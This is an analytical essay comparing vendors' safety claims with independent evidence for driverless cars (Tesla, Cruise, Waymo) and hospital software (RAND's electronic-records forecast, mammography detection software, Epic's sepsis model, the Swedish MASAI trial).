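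Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017. It sued in June after months without an answer, and NHTSA refused the request in July, saying disclosure could harm Tesla's competitive position. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, the arguments for secrecy did not persuade the judge, who thought the agency's investigator had simply divided airbag deployments by miles. NHTSA released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

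Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traces NHTSA's 40% figure to the agency's handling of incomplete mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and for most cars one or both were missing or the two did not match. NHTSA counted the miles it could not assign to before or after installation as zero.

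If a car's first mileage reading came at 9,000 miles, after it had received Autosteer, NHTSA counted no miles for it before Autosteer. If its airbag had gone off at 5,000 miles, the agency still counted the crash as "before", adding a crash but no miles to that total.

| Mileage records | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
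| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result, a 39% fall in the crash rate from 1.33 per million miles (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

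Two modest corrections remove the fall in the crash rate after Autosteer. The first excludes 18 crashes from the period before Autosteer that have no recorded miles for that period. The second adds about 59 million miles that NHTSA ignored, driven by cars with a gap between mileage readings, and divides them equally between the two periods. Both rates then come to 0.72 crashes per million miles. The equal split is arbitrary, but assigning more of the missing miles to the period before Autosteer would turn the fall into a rise.

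For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The data can't support the conclusion, which many people drew, that Autosteer caused crashes. The subset contains only 96 airbag crashes, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 143%.

The selection of cars could also have produced a rise. Tesla supplied records only for cars that had Autopilot. A car scrapped after a crash in 2015 never received the update, so its crash is missing, whereas a car scrapped after the update stayed in the data. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before Autosteer, 83 were back on the road afterwards, which suggests that the worst early crashes are missing. Quality Control Systems pointed out this problem itself and said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. It also noted a bias in the other direction, since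 some of the "before" miles predate the cars' automatic braking.

According to Claims Journal, Tesla replied that the analysis covered about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, and repeated that NHTSA had found no defect. The first point is fair, because Tesla had changed the hardware and software since 2016. But the company had cited the 40% figure in 2018, including after a driver died in California with Autopilot engaged. By May of that year, NHTSA was calling its own comparison "cursory" and saying it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked.

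Using insurance data, the Highway Loss Data Institute found that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### Tesla's later figures and promises

Tesla began publishing crash rates in 2018. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash for every 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.6 million miles without it. The comparison does not account for road type, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have few junctions and no pedestrians.

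Road type alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose Teslas crash 0.3 times per million miles on freeways and 0.9 times elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If owners drive 95% of their Autopilot miles on freeways but only 45% of their other miles there, they will average 3.0 million miles between crashes with Autopilot and 1.6 million without.

By the third quarter of 2025, Tesla was reporting about 6.4 million miles per crash with Autopilot and about 1 million without. The gap had widened partly because the figure for manual driving had fallen, which is odd given that the cars' safety equipment had steadily improved. The manual figure would fall if owners were using Autopilot for more of their easy miles, though a change in how Tesla counts crashes could also explain the drop. With the rates in the example, road type could explain at most a threefold gap, so Autopilot may well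 have some benefit.

Tesla has met none of the deadlines it set for self-driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The company started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

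By late July 2026 Tesla's cars had covered only 380,000 miles without a driver, according to *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance. A driverless fleet that matched human drivers would have a one-in-five chance of having no such crashes, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Five or more would be a bad sign, since a matching fleet would have that many only about 2% of the time. The distance is too short to assess the risk of deaths.

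### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors owned, made its main safety claim in April 2023. It said that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 92% fewer collisions in which they were the main contributor. In July it ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers".

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over. In its first written reports to NHTSA, Cruise described the impact but left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the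 country.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024. That November, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

Cruise also released very little mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate. They counted 41 crashes in driverless operation that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 32 of them in San Francisco. Cruise would have had to drive about 17 million miles for 41 crashes to match the human rate in the San Francisco area, 2.4 per million miles. It had announced roughly 5 million miles by the autumn of 2023, which implies a crash rate more than three times the human one.

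That estimate is rough, since the researchers used their judgement to count crashes and relied on company announcements for the mileage. It doesn't directly contradict the 54% claim, because Cruise had also counted minor bumps. A fleet can have fewer bumps than human drivers and still have more of the crashes that people report, a distinction Cruise's advertisements did not draw.

### Waymo's own comparison

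Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes its mileage by city and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so anyone can redo the calculations. Its employees have also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

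Waymo's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Assuming the human benchmark is exact makes the intervals below somewhat too narrow.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
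| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The reduction in injury crashes was 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions and 93% for crashes with pedestrians, but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, where a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though that figure could be due to chance.

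The human benchmark is the weakest part of Waymo's comparison. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimate by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 for the area. Waymo's figure includes a multiplier of about 1.5 for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS estimate includes Oakland and the suburbs.

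Waymo's approach is defensible because its cars do spend their time in those districts, but the size of the reduction depends on it. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is 55% lower than the human rate of 1.49 from the IIHS study, which covers the four urban areas. It is 69% lower if the human rate includes the allowance for unreported crashes. Both reductions are large, though smaller than 82%.

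Waymo is less careful in its publicity. In a post of 24 September 2026, it wrote that "the data is unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. (Tesla had also called its data "unequivocal", in 2016.) That figure is the central estimate of injury crashes prevented, so "at least" is wrong. The estimate would be about 510 without the allowance for unreported crashes.

### Outside checks on Waymo

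The IIHS study is the best independent check. It found that Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a rate ratio of 0.32 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The study estimated 19% more crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, but this estimate is based on three collisions and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's own, much longer record shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

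This examination was only partly independent. Two of the three researchers had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees, and all of the mileage came from Waymo. The operators also wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers read. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to code such descriptions, and the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model, but they worked from the same text.

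The judgement about which crashes people would report could also be too lenient. The language model, using a similar rule, rated 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 60% below that of human drivers.

Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 66% of crashes of human-driven cars above a severity threshold involved an injury, compared with 28% of driverless crashes and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. In response, Waymo makes the good point that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags inflated have fallen about as much as injury crashes.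 An empty car also does prevent injuries, because it has nobody inside to be hurt, though it adds traffic if it drives around between fares.

Waymo says that its service would have to raise total mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is too low for rides that replace human driving, because a robotaxi with a fifth of the human crash rate could drive almost five miles for each human mile it replaced before crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus journey replaces almost no driving, so it adds some risk from the first mile, and the threshold is too high.

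Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. This objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of the result depends on how many crashes would normally occur over Waymo's miles, and a thousand is enough. It is stronger for places and conditions where the fleet has barely driven, such as snow and freeways.

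In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman criticises companies for choosing favourable baselines, such as paid insurance claims alone. He also argues that an average can hide particular risks, including negligent driving and harm that shifts from one group to another. One such failure occurred when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, because a human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car.

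### The insurance-claims study

Liability claims avoid the problem of police reporting, because injured people have a strong reason to file them. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. The larger, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Employees of both companies wrote it, and Waymo published it.

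Waymo had nine property damage claims where the researchers expected 78 from human drivers, a reduction of 88%, and two bodily injury claims where they expected 26, a reduction of 92%. With so few claims, a 95% interval for the bodily injury reduction runs from about 72% to 99%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

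Liability claims mostly reflect who was at fault, so the study leaves out many crashes that a driverless car was involved in but did not cause. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the insurance trade association NAMIC says its members still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they can price automated miles differently.

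None of this evidence applies to other companies. The IIHS notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to do so, so the published figures are a favorable sample of the industry.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

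Waymo's record now includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing to cause their crashes.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. It also points to a simulation by company researchers in which its software replaced drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation covers only those crashes, so it can't show whether the software would cause deaths in situations people handle easily.

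Its table implies three crashes with a serious injury or a death by June 2026, so at most three were fatal unless police reports are still missing. At the urban rate from the IIHS study, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same 271 million miles. Even if all three were fatal, Waymo would need 352 million miles to show a lower rate than human drivers. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 352 million in late November.

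## Electronic health records and diagnostic software in hospitals

Hospitals can't count drug injuries as easily as Waymo can count its cars' crashes, because a harmful reaction to a medicine may look like part of the illness and staff may never record it as an error. Makers of medical software have nevertheless published or paid for specific estimates of what it would achieve. Electronic records, early software for reading mammograms and a widely used sepsis alarm all did worse in ordinary hospitals than those estimates suggested. Newer mammography software has done better in a large randomised trial with public and charitable funding.

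### RAND's forecast of 2005

The best-known forecast for electronic medical records came from RAND, the research organisation. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005), Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated that the records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety. They thought that better prevention and management of chronic disease could double the savings. The study's sponsors were Cerner and General Electric, which both sold record systems, and Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox.

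The most specific safety forecast concerned adverse drug events, which are injuries that medicines cause. RAND expected computerised order entry to prevent many of them. With order entry, a doctor types a prescription instead of writing it by hand, and the software warns of allergies, wrong doses or clashes with the patient's other drugs. Hillestad and colleagues estimated that it could eliminate 200,000 adverse drug events a year if every hospital installed it. For doctors' offices and clinics, they started from about eight million events a year, of which a third to a half were preventable, and assumed that order entry would avoid about two-thirds of the preventable ones:

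8 million × (1/3 to 1/2) × 2/3 ≈ 1.8 to 2.7 million events avoided

They settled on two million. Together, the two drug estimates were worth $4.5 billion a year, less than 6% of the headline saving.

*Technical Executive Summary* (Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi, 2005) reported that only about 9% of US hospitals had installed order entry at the beginning of 2004. RAND assumed that 90% of hospitals and practices would have electronic records after 15 years, but its drug estimates assumed that all of them had order entry. RAND expected about 37% of the benefit outside hospitals to come from doctors who worked alone. In its data, 11% of those doctors had adopted electronic records, compared with 38% of practices with more than 30 doctors.

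### The evidence behind the drug estimates

For hospitals, Bigelow and colleagues cite five papers, all with the Boston physician David Bates as first author. In *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry* (1998), Bates, Leape and colleagues compared wards of a Boston teaching hospital before and after the hospital introduced order entry. Serious errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%, but preventable injuries fell by only 17%, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

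Hillestad and colleagues extrapolated from the reduction in errors, but many errors do no harm. If order entry reduces errors by 55% but preventable injuries by only 17%, the benefit is less than a third of an estimate based on errors.

RAND's estimate of two million avoided events in doctors' offices drew on reports by the Center for Information Technology Leadership, a research group that had projected 2.1 million from its own model. RAND's figure therefore does not independently confirm the Center's. The Center described solid evidence on order entry outside hospitals as "sparse".

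RAND's researchers also set aside unfavourable results. They attributed reports of no effect or a negative effect to poor or unfinished implementation, and Bigelow and colleagues wrote that they had taken their data "from the literature on successes". They thought it "unduly pessimistic to assume that failures are forever". In 2005 Koppel and colleagues had reported that an order-entry system introduced new errors. Hillestad and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote and assumed there that a carefully redesigned system would not have the problem.

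Some of the data on savings came from companies that sold the systems. Bigelow and colleagues list 11 estimates of the share of transcription costs that a medical practice could save. The five from sellers' websites or from a report written for a seller average 96%, and the other six average 55%. Transcription was a small part of the $81 billion national total, so the difference hardly affects it, but the list offers a rare comparison of sellers' figures with other people's on the same question.

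Publicity made the estimate more impressive, as it had with the British forecast for driverless cars. The trade publication Health Imaging reported that electronic records could prevent 2.2 million adverse drug events and 400,000 deaths. The number of drug events matches RAND's estimate, but the number of deaths matches its calculation of how many would be prevented if all Americans controlled their weight, stopped smoking, ate well, exercised and took medication for blood pressure and cholesterol when they needed it. Bigelow and colleagues had found "little or no guidance" on how software could bring that about.

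### The Congressional Budget Office's objections

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, rejected RAND's total as a guide to policy. *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008), the office's paper, pointed out that RAND had estimated a potential effect rather than a likely one and had excluded studies that found no benefit. RAND had also measured savings against a scenario in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level. Hospitals were already buying these systems, so only savings from the additional purchases a new law caused could be attributed to that law.

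The office judged the evidence on drug errors in hospitals much more favorably. It cited studies in which health software reduced error rates by 50% to more than 90%. Three other studies had found no fall in adverse drug events, and the office suggested that the hospitals in them might have had poor systems, which is close to RAND's own reasoning. Outside hospitals it found much less evidence, and the one study it described showed no reduction. It also noted that pharmacies and health insurers already checked most prescriptions electronically for dangerous combinations. Order entry in a doctor's office would therefore catch some errors that the pharmacy's computer would have caught anyway.

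RAND replied in *Some Concerns About the CBO Study* that its estimates were conservative because they left out benefits such as medical research using the records. It admitted omitting "a few cases of negative effects", and assumed that systems which caused them "will not proliferate". Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that nothing in the reply changed his view. He added that he objected to the study's analysis and to how people had used it, but not to who had funded it.

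RAND's assumption about bad systems requires hospitals to notice the harm and buy something else. They may not, because doctors and nurses use the software but managers choose it, often with billing in mind. Two studies of children's hospitals show how much results can depend on the installation. Han and colleagues (2005) found that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced commercial order entry. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that the death rate at a Californian hospital fell by 20% after it did the same. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other changes could explain part of either result. A forecast based only on the Californian study would predict fewer deaths at every children's hospital that introduced order entry.

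### RAND's review of 2013

Eight years after the forecast, RAND published a review that no company had sponsored. Kellermann and Jones (2013) summarised it in a presentation, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, which concluded that the quality and efficiency of care were "only marginally better (if that)" and that studies had not shown the promised gains in safety. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals were using at least a basic electronic record.

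They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals that had not changed how they worked. They wrote that few sellers made products that were easy for clinicians to use, perhaps because clinicians weren't the main customers. They also defended their colleagues, writing that the predictions had failed because of how Americans had designed, installed and used the technology, "not because of shortcomings in their analysis".

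This defence is partly sound. Hillestad and colleagues had written that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen", and their 15-year adoption period ran to 2018, so 2013 was too early to judge them conclusively. Kellermann and Jones also noted that annual health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. RAND had projected savings of about $21 billion a year by the fifth year, and an $800 billion increase could easily hide a saving of that size.

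Low adoption became a weaker defence of RAND's forecast as electronic records spread. Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* reports that Congress provided $27 billion in 2009 to encourage doctors and hospitals to adopt them. RAND's forecast had helped to bring about such payments, according to AJMC's *In 2nd Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* (2013). By 2021, 96% of general hospitals and nearly four-fifths of office-based doctors had certified systems, close to what RAND had assumed. Yet the National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* notes that no study had shown a favourable overall effect across the industry.

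RAND's remaining conditions for its estimate of $81 billion in savings were that systems exchange data, that people use them effectively and that health care make "appropriate changes". The last condition has no definition that an evaluator could check, so someone could blame any shortfall in savings on changes that were not appropriate enough rather than on the forecast.

The estimate for adverse drug events in hospitals depends on fewer conditions. Bigelow and colleagues wrote that order entry could reduce these events even in a stand-alone system within one organisation, although links to other systems ought to help. They also judged this the best supported of the health benefits they studied. The lack of data exchange therefore can't excuse a shortfall in hospitals. The main remaining defence of the estimate is that the systems were used poorly, but a forecaster has to predict how well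 they will be used. RAND took its evidence from places where the systems had worked and applied it to the whole country. Many people used the resulting figure as a forecast, and for that purpose the analysis had a shortcoming.

Hospitals paid the sponsors for the systems whether or not the systems saved money. The New York Times reported in 2013 that revenue at Cerner, one of the sponsors, had nearly tripled since RAND's original study.

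### Drug errors after hospitals adopted order entry

Later research supports RAND on the direction of the effect and, in some hospitals, on its size. *The Effectiveness of Computerized Order Entry at Reducing Preventable Adverse Drug Events* (Nuckols et al., 2014) pooled studies that compared order entry with paper. With order entry, preventable injuries were 53% less frequent and medication errors 54% less frequent. The reduction in injuries is much larger than the 17% in the early Boston study, but most of the pooled studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted order entry, so other improvements may have contributed.

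Ordinary systems still miss many dangerous prescriptions. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) uses results from a test in which hospitals enter harmful orders for imaginary patients. The average hospital's software caught 54% of these orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018. The systems were better at simple checks, such as for allergies, than at complicated ones, such as whether a dose suits a patient with failing kidneys.

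To prevent harm, a warning also has to change what the doctor does. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the software warns about drug combinations the doctor chose deliberately. But clinicians who see dozens of unnecessary warnings a day are more likely to dismiss one that matters.

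In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions from 2018 at 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Drugs caused 39% of the 978 adverse events, or nearly 14 drug events per 100 admissions. In 1995 Bates and another team had reported 6.5 per 100 at two Boston hospitals that still relied largely on paper. The later reviewers searched more thoroughly, and hospitals now treat sicker people with more drugs, so the increase doesn't mean that order entry failed. Without a baseline that allows for those changes, nobody can say whether order entry prevents 200,000 events a year, so any realisation ratio would be a guess.

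The estimate for doctors' offices is ten times larger but has weaker support. Kaushal, Kern and colleagues (2010) found that errors fell from 42.5 to 6.6 per 100 prescriptions at New York practices that adopted electronic prescribing. Many of the errors on paper prescriptions were problems such as missing information, which a pharmacist could resolve by telephone. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that two million fewer Americans are injured each year.

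### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection was the first diagnostic software that hospitals used on a large scale. It analysed mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and marked areas that might be cancer. The radiologist was supposed to read the image first, then reconsider it after seeing the marks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system, from the Californian company R2 Technology, in 1998.

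R2 sponsored one of the main studies supporting its mammography software and employed some of the researchers. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues collected earlier mammograms of women who later had cancer diagnosed at screening. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of the cancers had been visible enough on the earlier images to justify calling the woman back. R2's software marked 89 of them, or 77%, and the researchers concluded that it could reduce the number of such missed cancers by the same percentage.

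That conclusion describes the software's potential benefit, because it assumes that a radiologist will always act on a correct mark among the false ones. Freer and Ulissey (2001) tested the software in conditions closer to ordinary use. They read 12,860 mammograms at a Texas breast centre, first without the software and then with it. They found 41 cancers unaided and eight more after seeing the marks, an increase of almost 20%. But a radiologist who knows that the software's marks will follow may look less carefully the first time, which would make the software seem more useful than it is.

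Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection in 2001. By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres introduced computer-aided detection software during that time. The researchers compared those centres' results before and after the change, and with the results of centres that never had the software.

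Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital images and newer software in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They studied about 626,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 centres between 2003 and 2009. Public research funders supported both studies.

| Result | Fenton, before software | Fenton, after | Lehman, without software | Lehman, with |
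|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the first study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was not. False alarms rose by almost a third, from 9.8% to 12.8% of healthy women, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The software's defenders could reasonably reply that only seven centres had adopted it and that their radiologists were still learning to ignore false marks.

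Lehman and colleagues answered most of that objection. By the time of their study, radiologists had years of experience with the software and the extra false alarms had gone, but the software still brought no benefit. In the same study, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with the software and some without, and they found a smaller share of cancers with it. One explanation is that they trusted the software and paid less attention to areas it had not marked, an example of behavioural adaptation.

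The Texas study suggested an increase of almost 20% in cancers found. The increase at Fenton's seven centres was about 1%, and Lehman and colleagues found none, so the realisation ratio is close to zero. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the software costs the United States more than $400 million a year.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest US seller of electronic health record software, included a sepsis alarm in its product. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic's model calculates a risk score from the patient's record about every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

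In documents for its customers, Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model's improvement over chance was between two-fifths and half of what Epic reported.

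At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Timing seems to explain most of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the three hours afterwards, their result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often ordered tests and drugs because they suspect sepsis. A model can score well by detecting those orders in the record, but an alert at that point doesn't help the patient.

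Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found the same pattern in about 77,000 hospital stays. Epic's model scored 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole stay and 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only the predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it scored 0.53, barely better than chance.

Epic objected that the 2021 study had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold wouldn't have changed the result, because the area under the curve covers every possible threshold. Retraining the model on local patients might have changed it. In 2022, Epic released a version that hospitals train on their own data.

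The older model may also have been useful in some places. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 patients in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. Staff who saw the model's alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for staff who did not. The alerts also went to a pharmacist, who could act on them at once. An inaccurate alarm can therefore still speed up treatment if someone is assigned to respond, but the trial was too small to establish whether the alerts saved lives.

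### The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography

Mammography software improved greatly after hospitals began using neural networks, which learn to recognise cancer from large collections of images instead of looking for features that engineers have chosen. The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. Researchers recruited women at four sites in the national screening programme and randomly assigned half to screening with the software (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics*).

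In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the Transpara software first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also showed the radiologists suspicious areas.

An interim safety analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The researchers reported the results as evidence that detection had not declined, and continued the trial.

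The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Radiologists missed some of these tumours at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up on 105,915 women.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
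|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a trial in which radiologists using diagnostic software found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44% less reading. The Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres paid for the trial. Lehman and colleagues had earlier found no increase in cancers detected with computer-aided detection.

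The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rates imply about 82 cases with the software and 93 without, a reduction of 12%, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cases to about 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the new method was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did so without establishing that the method prevents interval cancers. The medical reference service epocrates does note that fewer of the interval cancers in the software group were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types.

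The two detection figures also leave it unclear how much the additional diagnoses help. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the software group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find these early. Others might never have caused the woman any trouble, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. The European panel noted that most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it took as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

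Even here, tests on old images suggested a larger benefit than the trial produced. In Norwegian records, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists had acted on all of those scores, they could have prevented almost half of interval cancers. In the Swedish trial, interval cancers fell by 12%. The comparison is loose, because the trial used the top score to call in a second reader and not to recall the woman automatically. R2's figure of 77% had the same weakness.

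### Differences in technology, use and testing

Better image recognition accounts for some of the improvement since computer-aided detection, but the software's role also changed. The older systems added marks to every mammogram and left the rest of the work as it was. In the Swedish trial, the software's score determined how many radiologists read each image, so they could spend more of their time on the women at highest risk. The trial included the kind of change to working practice that RAND had assumed hospitals would make.

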